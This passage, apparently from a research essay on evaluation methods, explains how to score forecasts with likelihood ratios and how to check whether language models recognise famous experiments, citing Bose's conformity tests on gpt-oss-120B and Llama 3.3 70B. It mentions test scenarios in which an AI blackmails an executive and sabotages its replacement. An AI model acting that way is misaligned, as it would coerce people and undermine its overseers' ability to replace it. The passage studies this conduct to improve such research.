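These calculations treat each run as independent, but 200 runs of one thriller test only one thriller. A difference in results could arise because the matching plain log is harder to follow or accidentally leaves out the agent's password. It would be better to write 20 pairs of stories and logs, run each version ten times, and calculate the interval from the 20 differences. That interval may be wider, but it shows whether the result is likely to hold for a new story.

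### Scoring ten forecasts

One experiment can mislead, so a fairer test of a general account is to score a list of its predictions. For example, someone might make ten forecasts about different tropes, giving each an 80 percent chance of coming true, while a rival gives each 50 percent. The likelihood ratio for the whole list is the product of the ratios for the individual forecasts:

- If eight come true: (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9, in favor of the trope account.
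- If five come true: (0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or about 9 to 1 in favor of the rival.

Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.6 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4, so one failure cancels about two successes. With seven successes, the ratio is only 1.7. With six, it favors the rival by 2.3 to 1, even though the trope account was right more often than not. The trope account predicted an 80 percent success rate, so it loses support when the actual rate is well below that.

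The rival's probabilities matter as much as the account's own. Suppose an account gave each of 13 forecasts 80 percent and nine succeeded, the same count as in *Strangers to Themselves*. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.8 against a rival that gave each forecast 50 percent, but 1,024 against one that gave each 20 percent. Someone could therefore inflate the score by inventing an implausible rival. To prevent this, people who hold the rival view should write its forecasts.

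The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent. Ten forecasts about rewordings of the same story might all succeed or fail together, in which case ten successes would give a ratio closer to 1.6 than to 110. The list also has to include every forecast, because the calculation would be meaningless if someone made 20 and published only the best ten.

### Checking whether the model recognizes the experiment

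Even a prediction that meets all these conditions can succeed for the wrong reason. A model may have read about an experiment and reproduce the published result when it sees the same setup. Bose designed a control for this, using studies such as Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. A participant has to say which of several lines matches another in length, after other people have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group.

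Bose gave language models a text version in which five scripted participants answered first. Some prompts named the Asch experiment, while others described an ordinary group task. Bose also wrote a version of the task that matched strings of symbols instead of lines, so that models were less likely to have seen it before. The model gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly, went along with the wrong answer this often:

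| Task | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Matching symbols | 0% | 39.2% |

The model never gave in to social pressure when the name was absent. Someone who had run only the top right condition might have concluded that it gives in to social pressure in general. When it did conform, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead.

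The Llama 3.3 70B model hardly conformed in either case until Bose also told it that it was cooperative and valued group harmony. When Bose did this and named the experiment, the model conformed 46.2 percent of the time on the familiar task and 3.8 percent on the new symbol task. This suggests that it was recalling the famous experiment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the symbol task may have been harder. Llama models made more mistakes on it even when working alone.

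New content doesn't rule out every kind of recognition. In another experiment, Bose tested whether gpt-oss-120B would prefer a safe option more when the prompt described outcomes as gains rather than losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference was 62 percentage points on the textbook problem and 79 points on new content. The model can't have been copying a remembered figure for the textbook problem, but it may have learned the general pattern expected in such experiments. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the increase could also be a quirk of those scenarios.

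The same control would work for tropes. An experimenter could compare story and plain versions of the well-known scenario in which an AI blackmails an executive, then do the same for a new scenario with the same trope but different people, secrets and jobs. If the story version raised misbehavior by 20 points in the well-known scenario but only 2 points in the new one, the model would probably be reproducing reports about the original experiment. An increase of about 15 points in both would be much better evidence for the trope explanation. Readers would first have to confirm that the new scenario contains the trope, because changing too many details might remove it.

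Bose also proposes giving the model an incorrect label, but hasn't yet tried it. In the server test, the experimenter could tell the model that the study is about whether AI agents sacrifice themselves for their owners. If the model then stopped sabotaging its replacement in the thriller version, it would be following the label rather than the story. Some runs should have no label, since the model could infer from even a correct one which result the experimenter expects.
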